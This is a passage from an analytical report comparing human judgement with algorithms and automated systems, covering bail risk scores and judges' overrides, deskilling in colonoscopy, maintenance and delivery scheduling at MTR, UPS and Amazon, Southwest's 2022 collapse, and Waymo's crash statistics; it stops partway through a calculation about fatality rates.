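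As evidence, Doctronic cited a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. This again measures agreement with doctors, and on a different task from renewing prescriptions. Showing that the pilot is safe would require data from the renewals themselves, such as whether its patients had more harmful drug reactions than similar patients who renewed through a doctor. The comparison should also count missed doses, because a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine.

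### Do doctors lose skill?

Most of these arrangements rely on people to handle what the machine can't. That becomes a problem if using the machine makes people worse at working without it, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues also mention. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight such growths on the screen.

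In the three months before they began using the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The result is more worrying because the doctors were experienced.

But the study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or seen patients at lower risk. Even with the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it was introduced. Loss of skill can't easily explain that, since they had the software's help. Some of the fall in detection without AI therefore probably has another cause.

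The study also can't distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary habit of waiting for the software to point things out. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then compare how well both groups do without it on similar patients. Meanwhile, hospitals that expect doctors to take over when the machine fails could run some sessions without AI and track each doctor's detection rate in them.

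## Field studies of judges and managers who overrule a machine

When a radiologist misses a cancer on a scan, it usually becomes apparent later. But a judge who jails a defendant before trial may never learn whether detention was necessary, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. The court's records look the same whether she prevented a crime or jailed someone who would have come back on time.

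Judges are hard to compare with an algorithm because the records show only what released defendants did next. Researchers can check the outcome when the algorithm would have jailed someone the judge released, but not when it would have released someone the judge jailed. This is called the *selective labels problem*. Researchers can't simply assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have known something that the records leave out, as in a broken-leg case. Employers have the same problem, since they never see how rejected applicants would have worked.

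### What lenient judges reveal

Many courts give each case to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 people, and the lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one 80. The court recorded how the lenient judge's 90 later behaved, so a researcher can have an algorithm choose the 10 it rates riskiest to be jailed and look at the records of the other 80. If 9 of those 80 got into trouble, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices than the strict judge.

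The comparison can only test whom to jail in addition to the ten defendants the lenient judge jailed. It doesn't show how those ten would have behaved if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York City's bail judges with a machine-learning algorithm, using the assignment of cases to judges among other methods. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

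The estimated reduction in jailing depends on stronger assumptions than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. An algorithm that jails far fewer people must release many whom the judges jailed, and the simulation has to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. If the judges had good reasons for jailing them that aren't in the data, the true gain would be smaller. The simulation also assumes that the algorithm makes every decision, so it doesn't show what would happen if judges received the predictions only as advice.

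Later work in New York also suggests that some judges predict badly. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges there have to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

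### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges already received a risk score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The score ran from 1 to 6, and a 6 for the risk of a new arrest produced a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

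A judge might override the score only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is a difference in values rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. To estimate outcomes for defendants who had been detained, they measured how misconduct varied between stricter and more lenient judges, then extended the trend to a judge who released everyone below the cut-off.

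By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by picking the same number of people to release at random.

The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the comparison with the score. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. Angelova and colleagues also calculate that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% under the judges. But the standard error of the 14.7% is one point, nearly as large as the gap.

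All these figures depend on what the lenient judges' decisions reveal. If the researchers had not used the assignment of cases to judges, the same data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the score. The main result held when they extended the trend in other ways. When they more cautiously went only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

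### What the better judges did differently

The successful judges owed their results to more than luck. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

The judges who did better overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which judges did better. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

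The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the score left out. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

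This suggests letting the better judges override the machine and restricting the rest. But the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, even with more than three years of cases. A court could more easily train all its judges to consider the facts that the better ones used, though the study did not test whether such training works.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

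Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score by showing it to court commissioners in a random half of hearings. Commissioners do the work of a judge at an arrested person's first hearing, where they choose between cash bail, which the person must pay to get out, and a signature bond, which requires no payment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They counted two kinds of error: cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new offence without it, and a signature bond for someone who then did commit one.

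Nobody can count the needless cash bail directly, but random assignment lets researchers compare the two groups' errors. The groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend on a signature bond, so that unknown number cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. The invented figures below illustrate the subtraction.

| Per 1,000 arrested people | Score hidden | Score shown |
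|---|---|---|
| Given cash bail | 250 | 300 |
| Given a signature bond and offended | 150 | 130 |
| Total errors if 220 would offend on a signature bond | 330 | 340 |
| Total errors if 250 would offend on a signature bond | 300 | 310 |

If 220 people would offend and 150 of them did so on signature bonds, the other 70 must be among the 250 given cash bail. The remaining 180 people in that group would then have been given cash bail needlessly. If 250 people would offend instead of 220, both totals change, but showing the score still adds ten errors. The method requires that the score affect people's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision.

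In the real data, the score made little difference. Commissioners agreed with its recommendation in 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and 76% when they could, but their error rate did not improve significantly, according to an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

The score never decided a case alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate its performance within a range. Even so, it would clearly have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed. The researchers found that commissioners deciding without the score were preferable if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new offence. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the score was not found preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. These results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, and the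 researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

The final report on the whole trial also found that the score achieved little. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the commissioner could see the score, against 58% when it was hidden. Yet across all scores, 28% of people whose score was shown committed new offences, against 27% of those whose score was hidden, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

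Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail may hardly have affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision and not under another. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented little crime, although they could have spared people needless cash bail.

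### Why the two courts seem to disagree

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the score, but the commissioners in Dane County did better than theirs. This may be partly because the two scores differed in quality, since the city had developed its own and tested it on local defendants. The studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well the judges and the score ranked people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas commissioners imposed it in 25%.

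A risk score can rank people well and still lead to too much bail if the cut-off is badly chosen, as can happen with a diagnostic test. Some of the errors in Dane County may therefore have come from the formula that turned risk scores into recommendations. A court considering such a tool should first decide what share of people it is willing to release, then test whether those people are better chosen by score or by a judge.

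### Managers who overrule a test or a stock system

Overrides also tend to do badly in business, where the aim is easier to state. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers saw the results but could hire anyone they liked. An early version of the paper reports that the firms introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, and that workers hired with it stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often overruled the test made worse hires on average.

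Managers' overrides were not randomly assigned, so managers who often overruled the test may have differed in other ways, such as running a workplace that people were keen to leave. How long workers stay is also only part of their value. A manager might knowingly choose someone who would work very well for a year over someone who would work adequately for three.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment, published in 2020, at a car parts retailer that used software to make stocking decisions. The experiment varied whether merchants could override the software. Their overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average. But they increased it for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the software had little sales history to learn from and the merchants knew something about future demand.

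The merchants' results resemble those of the bail judges. Most overrides reduced accuracy or lost money, but some people did better than the machine when they had relevant information that it lacked. A retailer can act on this more easily than a court can, because it is easier to tell which products are new than which judges are skilled.

### Would a newer system do better?

The bail scores in these studies are simple by current standards. They add up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, which a person could do by hand. A more sophisticated formula may not help much if it uses the same facts. In the mid-Atlantic city, the simple score predicted misconduct nearly as well as a machine-learning algorithm of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used.

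Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model, Meta's Llama 3, on the Dane County cases. It too was harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. This is weak evidence about current systems because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and received only the age and criminal record used in the score, from which no model can infer a defendant's mental health or finances.

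A fairer test would give a current model everything the judge sees. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A language model could read the same report, including the details that the score ignored. It might then match the best judges, or it might give weight to the same irrelevant details as the weaker ones. The newest research doesn't settle this. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review, concludes that such tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions little, if at all, and that researchers still know little about how judges respond to AI advice.

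### Judges with other aims

A judge may override a risk score for reasons other than predicting misconduct better. She may think it wrong to jail a mother for a minor offence, even if the mother is likely to miss her court date. If researchers then evaluated the judge's decision by counting missed court dates, her deliberate choice would look like a mistake.

This objection is weaker for the mid-Atlantic judges, because the law there lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that judges care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the score. The less accurate judges didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who predicted better tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants who posed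 the same risk.

The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider punishment and other aims as well as the risk of a new crime. A score that predicts only reoffending therefore can't show that their overrides were wrong.

Judges may also want to protect themselves from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, people can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a person she jailed would have behaved well. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a release goes wrong. Elections seem to make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing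 re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have done little for public safety.

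## Automated scheduling in daily operation

Unlike a bail judge, who has to guess what a defendant will do, a maintenance planner usually knows how long each job takes and what it needs. Her difficulty is that there are far too many possible plans to compare. One crew can do ten jobs in 3,628,800 different orders (10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1), which a computer checking a million orders a second could get through in under four seconds. With 20 jobs, even the computer can't try every order, because that would take about 77,000 years.

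### How a scheduling program works

A scheduling program searches for the plan that best meets its objective while obeying every hard rule, such as a ban on two crews occupying the same stretch of track.

Suppose one crew has three jobs. Job A takes 3 hours, B takes 1 hour and C takes 2 hours. C is urgent, so it has a weight of 4, while A and B each have a weight of 1. A schedule's score is the sum of each job's weight times its finishing time in hours, and a lower score is better. In the order A, B, C, the jobs finish after 3, 4 and 6 hours, so the score is 3 + 4 + (4 × 6) = 31. The last column shows the score the program would calculate if somebody had forgotten to record that C was urgent and given it a weight of 1.

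| Order | True cost | Cost if C's weight is entered as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 31 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 29 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 29 | 11 |
| B, C, A | 19 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 19 | 13 |
| C, B, A | 17 | 11 |

The best order is C, B, A. A quick way to find it is to put the jobs with the most weight per hour of work first. C has 2 per hour, B has 1 and A has a third. If A comes just before B, swapping them makes A finish one hour later, which adds 1 to the weighted total of finishing times, and B finish three hours earlier, which subtracts 3. This rule always finds the best order for a single crew with no other restrictions, but it may not if, for example, B has to wait for a spare part.

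Most real programs therefore have to search. Many begin with a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as placing the most urgent jobs first, and then try swaps to improve the result. A genetic algorithm keeps a large collection of schedules, combines parts of the better ones, makes small random changes and repeats. These methods can find very good schedules but can't prove that nothing better exists.

Mathematical optimisation can prove that a schedule is the best possible because it rules out whole groups of schedules at once, much as a chess engine drops bad moves. Once the program has found the order C, B, A at a cost of 17, it can ignore every order that starts with A. In those orders, C would finish after five hours at the earliest, so A and C alone would cost 23. On a large problem the full proof may take too long, but the program can stop early and report how far its best schedule could be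 from the optimum.

Any such proof applies only to the objective somebody entered. With C's weight entered as 1, the program picks the order B, C, A, whose true cost is 19. A planner who knew that C was urgent could do at least as well by putting C first.

### Night work on Hong Kong's railway

The MTR Corporation, which runs Hong Kong's railway, has about four to five hours each night to maintain its tracks. *Engineering Works Scheduling for Hong Kong's Rail Network* (Chun and Suen, 2014) reports more than 2,600 jobs a week, involving over 10,000 maintenance staff. More than 200 of the jobs need a stretch of track to themselves. Neither author was a neutral observer, since Andy Chun, of City University of Hong Kong, designed the scheduling program and Ted Suen was MTR's chief information officer.

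Before 2004, planners from several departments of Hong Kong's MTR Corporation met every week and allocated engineering jobs one at a time, keeping 60 to 70 rules in mind. Chun, Yeung and colleagues put these rules into a program, which they describe in *Scheduling Engineering Works for the MTR Corporation in Hong Kong* (2005). Most of the rules were already in written regulations, but the developers also had to ask planners about unwritten practice and grey areas. One rule keeps people working on foot at least 600 metres from a section of track reserved for work with the power on. Newscana's *The AI boss that deploys Hong Kong's subway engineers* (2014), a copy of a *New Scientist* article, gives a later total of 200 rules, including noise limits near homes.

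The developers first used a genetic algorithm alone. It found good schedules, but the planners struggled to see why one schedule scored higher than another. Chun and colleagues therefore had the program place high-priority jobs using the planners' rules of thumb and kept the genetic algorithm for the rest. *New Scientist* still described the system as a genetic algorithm in 2014, but Chun and Suen mention no genetic step in their account of the redesigned version. That version takes the most urgent and earliest requests first, combines nearby jobs to free staff and equipment, then goes through the remaining requests again to fit more in.

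People still approve the plan, which the program drafts before the weekly meeting for the planners to review there. Staff can add urgent repairs by hand, and the program then moves less important work. If it can't schedule a job, it lists the rules or shortages that prevented it. The plan is therefore advice, although the planners probably reconsider few of the 2,600 jobs they review at a meeting. Chun told Slashdot that the program assigns engineers to tasks but leaves them to decide how to do the work.

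### Where MTR's savings came from

Chun and colleagues compared the program's schedules with 21 weeks of human-made schedules. The human schedules broke an average of five to ten hard rules a day, while the program's broke none. Some of the breaches were typing errors, and staff had corrected the real breaches before anyone started work. The program's schedules scored about as well as the human ones or better on the scheduling objective.

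The paper concludes that the two sets of schedules are "comparable in quality". *New Scientist* said that the program managed the work "more efficiently than any human could", which is a fair description of its speed, since it drafts in minutes what used to take a long meeting.

The most often quoted savings are two days of planning a week and an extra 30 minutes of work a night, with the extra half-hour valued at $800,000 a year. These figures appear in METRO Magazine's *Hong Kong rail uses artificial intelligence to deploy engineers* (2014), which took them from *New Scientist*. Chun and Suen put the total productivity gain at more than $1 million a year. None of these figures is based on a comparison with a control group.

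The extra 30 minutes may have little to do with better schedules. Chun and Suen attribute it to faster dispatching, the process of letting crews start once the trains have stopped. Lai and Chun, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence for a Computerized Maintenance Scheduling System*, report that a controller needed 75 seconds to grant a crew access to the track by hand and 33 seconds with the new software. A railway could make the same improvement and still have people draw up the schedules.

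Lai and Chun also report that the no-show rate for booked work on foot fell from about 30%, before MTR had a computerised booking system, to 4.1% in February 2005. MTR introduced the booking system two years before it added the scheduling program, so better booking could explain much of the change.

Chun and Suen credit the program with contributing to MTR's 99.9% on-time rate. But MTR already scored 99.7% for punctuality and 99.9% for train delivery in 2004, and the program began producing weekly schedules only in October of that year. The most credible claim is that the program saves planners time. To find out whether the program also got more maintenance done, MTR could have had people and the program draft the plan in alternate weeks and counted the jobs that crews finished.

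### The routes UPS drivers could not use

The American parcel company UPS spent years developing a routing program called ORION, and the first version failed. ORION sets the order in which roughly 55,000 US drivers each make their 140 or so to 160 daily stops. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes the project from inside the company.

The first version looked for a low-cost route that met every promised delivery time. UPS staff followed its routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The routes followed no regular pattern from day to day, so drivers would lose habits such as avoiding a school as the children leave. The program ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have to hunt for parcels. It also left some businesses that expected early deliveries until the end of the day. Errors in the maps made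 these problems worse. UPS stopped testing and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or drop it.

UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few written rules about what made a good route, so the team spent months building routes by hand to find out. They then recorded what they learned as penalties in the objective for serving a customer much earlier or later in the route than usual, and for left turns and zigzagging across busy streets.

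UPS estimated that ORION would cost $295 million to build and install. It counted $320 million in savings by the end of 2015 and expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver was using ORION. A finance unit with no stake in the project checked the figures, which makes them more credible than MTR's.

These figures still compare results before and after the route program was introduced, and UPS changed more than the routes. In the first test on a whole depot, in York, Pennsylvania, overall results did not improve until staff had corrected the maps and other data and trained the drivers and managers. Later, the installation team could leave a depot only after the depot had shown a set level of improvement for at least two weeks. This was a sensible way to run the project, but it meant that depots would nearly always show an improvement by the time the team left, whatever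 had caused it. A trial that gave some depots only the better maps and training, and others the route program as well, would show how much the program itself added.

Holland and colleagues say that ORION does better than drivers on average, but that some drivers still beat it and it misses things a person would easily notice.

### Couriers who choose their own order

Drivers often ignore the delivery order a program gives them. Li and Phillips (2018) studied deliveries by a large soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) reports their finding that 75% of the deliveries did not follow the planned sequence.

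Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul examined 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They predicted the travel time between stops, calculated the fastest route through each courier's remaining stops, and compared the next stop on that route with the one the courier chose. Couriers strongly preferred the nearest stop, even when another order would have saved time overall. This preference was stronger in rush hour and when couriers had many parcels left.

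Always choosing the nearest stop can waste time. For example, a courier on a straight street has one stop two minutes to the west, one a minute to the east and one five minutes to the east. If she always goes to the nearest remaining stop, she goes east, back west, then east again, which takes 11 minutes, while going west first takes 9.

The couriers' routes took 91% longer than the best ones on average, and 54% longer at the median, according to the researchers' predictions. The gap was larger for inexperienced couriers and on long routes. These figures probably exaggerate how much time the couriers' choices wasted. The researchers didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so the couriers weren't necessarily departing from a plan they had been given. The comparison route was also the fastest possible by the model's predictions, so no courier could beat it. A courier who took a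 longer route to reach an office while its reception was open would look slow.

On average, actual travel also took 98% longer than predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul infer that the couriers knew no more about traffic than what was already in the model. But nobody drove the model's routes, which might also have taken much longer than predicted. A company could settle this by randomly choosing days on which its drivers must follow the program's order.

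Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul review other studies with mostly similar results. Radiologists who departed from their assigned order for reading scans tended to do the quick ones first and group similar ones together, and they got through less work. The more experienced radiologists departed from it more often but were also more productive. In a field experiment with vending machines, staff often ignored advice about which products to stock, with no loss in performance, and followed it more when the program took account of their own beliefs. As with the merchants who overrode stocking software, it matters whether the person departing from the plan knows something useful.

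Amazon and DHL now try to build drivers' behaviour into their routing programs. If experienced drivers repeatedly avoid the same street at the same hour, the program's map or objective is probably missing something. But copying drivers could also teach the program their bad habits, such as always going to the nearest stop, so a company should first check which of their changes to the planned route save time.

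### Amazon managers who add staff by hand

The same disagreement has arisen in Amazon's warehouses, where the company is testing software that decides how many people should work in each area. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider investigation, reports that managers repeatedly overrode the software. They complained that it took people away from areas that urgently needed them and ignored differences between workers. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a fuller summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that some managers asked engineers to switch the automation off and that some warehouses altered time records to conceal working hours.

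According to internal Amazon documents, the software could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The documents also said that Amazon couldn't measure the software's accuracy unless managers had to follow it, and enforcement was the goal for 2026. Amazon replied that the report's premise was wrong, that it was running a pilot in a small number of US warehouses, and that managers still made the final decisions. It described the savings as theoretical.

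Amazon has a point about measurement. If a manager secretly adds five people to a shift and it goes well, the records don't show how it would have gone with the program's number. But enforcing the program's plan on every shift would remove the comparison with managers' own choices. Enforcing it on randomly chosen shifts would show whether the program or the managers chose better, and could also reveal when managers should be free to add staff.

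### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

People cannot override a plan if nobody knows where the workers are. Southwest Airlines had this problem in December 2022, after a severe winter storm hit much of the United States just before Christmas. According to the US Department of Transportation, Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. Other large airlines flew through the same storm and recovered within a few days.

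A cancelled flight leaves pilots and cabin crew in the wrong city for their next one, and crew who have waited too long can't fly because of legal limits on working hours. Southwest had software to reassign them. Its executives said afterwards that the software had worked as designed, but that it was designed to fix upcoming flights, not to process a large backlog of past changes. Crew members had to phone in their locations, and some waited hours to get through. Without up-to-date locations, even perfect scheduling software would have assigned people to flights they couldn't reach.

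Southwest's staff then tried to match crews to aircraft by hand, but new cancellations kept undoing their work. The airline eventually cut its timetable to about a third for several days to get people and planes back in position. While a radiologist can read a scan if the software breaks down, people can't easily take over scheduling on this scale, because the airline needed a program to handle so many combinations in the first place. A more realistic fallback is to make the problem smaller by cutting flights, as Southwest did, but much sooner.

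The software was one of several causes. Southwest's aircraft tend to fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub, which spreads disruption further. The airline also later admitted that it had not prepared well enough for extreme cold at some airports.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public schools worked with Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT on the related problems of bus routes and school start times. The three researchers reported in 2019 that the routing program let the district run 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year. The schedule of start times failed, even though the program that produced it had good data and enough time.

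The attempt to change school start times went badly. Schools share buses, so changing one school's hours affects others. The school committee wanted teenagers to start later, because they lose sleep when school starts early, and younger children to finish before late afternoon. The researchers' program searched for times that met these goals while keeping bus costs down. The committee unanimously approved the policy in December 2017, and the district published the new times the next day.

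Some primary schools would have started at 7:15 and finished at 1:15, and many parents could not have collected a child in the middle of a working day. After two weeks of protests, the district withdrew the plan. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts argued in the *Boston Globe* that people shouldn't blame the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked. That is fair to the program, and the old timetable also disadvantaged some people, including teenagers who had to start very early. But the officials had asked for too little. They could have shown parents several possible timetables before voting to learn which changes families could not manage, while it was still easy to add rules against them.

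The bus routes succeeded in the same district, with the same researchers, probably because the objective covered most of what people cared about. Switching buses matters very little to a child who still reaches school on time, but a parent whose child now finishes school at 1:15 may have to give up a job.

### Shifts that change with demand

Retail workers have less power than Boston's parents to get a schedule withdrawn. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports that many employers use algorithms that frequently change workers' shifts to match expected customer numbers. If the algorithm's objective counts only wages and sales, changing a shift at short notice adds no cost, even though the worker may have to find new childcare or lose pay she was counting on.

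Unstable shifts can also cost the employer money. *Doing Well by Doing Good* reports a randomised experiment that began in 2015 at the clothing chain Gap, in which some stores adopted more stable and predictable scheduling. Productivity in those stores rose by 5.1% compared with stores that kept their usual scheduling, and they sold more with fewer hours of labour. The experiment tested scheduling practices rather than software, so it doesn't show that a human scheduler would have done better than a program. But it suggests that Gap's usual way of scheduling left out something that affected its profits. A company could account for this in a scheduling program by adding a penalty for each late change to a shift, much as UPS did for changes to a driver's usual route.

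## Safety records of machines that act without a person

MTR's planners see the program's plan before any crew goes onto the track, but nobody sees a driverless taxi's decision to brake until the car has braked. Machines that act without prior review leave an operating record, a count of the crashes, false accusations or other harm that happened in ordinary use. Such a record can cover far more cases than a trial. But nobody assigns journeys to people and machines at random, so researchers have to find a human comparison elsewhere, and a poor choice can make either people or machines look safer than they are.

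### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average local drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's counts but not uncertainty in the human rate.

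| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed version of this analysis and covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% lower than the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%). In Waymo's newer figures, about half the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, where the reduction is only 48%.

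The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense areas, Waymo's researchers weight the figures for each part of a city by the share of the taxis' mileage driven there.

People also fail to report many crashes, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. The researchers assume that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.8 per million miles. Even without this correction, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower. The other two rows have no such correction, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage.

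Waymo employees did most of this work, so an independent check is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read individual crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, 68% fewer than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

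Reading crash reports involves judgement, but the people who read them would have had to wrongly dismiss about 136 Waymo crashes for the two rates to be equal. The advantage varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage, because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. That method can cover every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

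### What the critics dispute

Average drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, are the right comparison for a city that wants to know how Waymo affects road safety. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo acknowledges that there is no public data to support one across a wide range of outcomes. The pressure group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) says this is wrong. Only three serious Waymo crashes were on record up to June, so any such comparison depends heavily on how the analyst counts them.

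New cars could also explain part of the advantage, since they have better safety equipment. Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Its taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. The age of the car therefore seems to explain very little of the advantage.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects several other objections. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan notes that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The human figures also exclude freeways, so the comparison is reasonably fair for city streets, but it provides no evidence about freeways or snow. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University notes that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for around half of their Californian miles, so nobody inside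 can be injured on those trips. This can't explain most of the gap, because Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Injury crashes involving pedestrians also fell, from an expected 93 to seven.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get stuck, and that outsiders don't know how often. The safety record therefore comes from a fleet with people on call. If Waymo cut the number of staff per car, its past crash rate might no longer apply.

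Koopman also thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Waymo's December 2025 recall, issued because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, supports him. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator is now examining whether the fix worked on 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The fault could kill a child, but Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so it would not appear in a table of crashes.

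Even with these objections, Waymo's cars are unlikely to be more dangerous than average drivers on the streets they use now. Two groups using different methods found large reductions in injury crashes. The remaining doubts are mostly about other roads, future software and deaths.

### Why deaths need more miles

American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the official rate for 2024 as 1.19. Suppose that a machine is exactly as dangerous as that. The chance that it drives *n* million miles without a death is

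e^(−0.012*n*).

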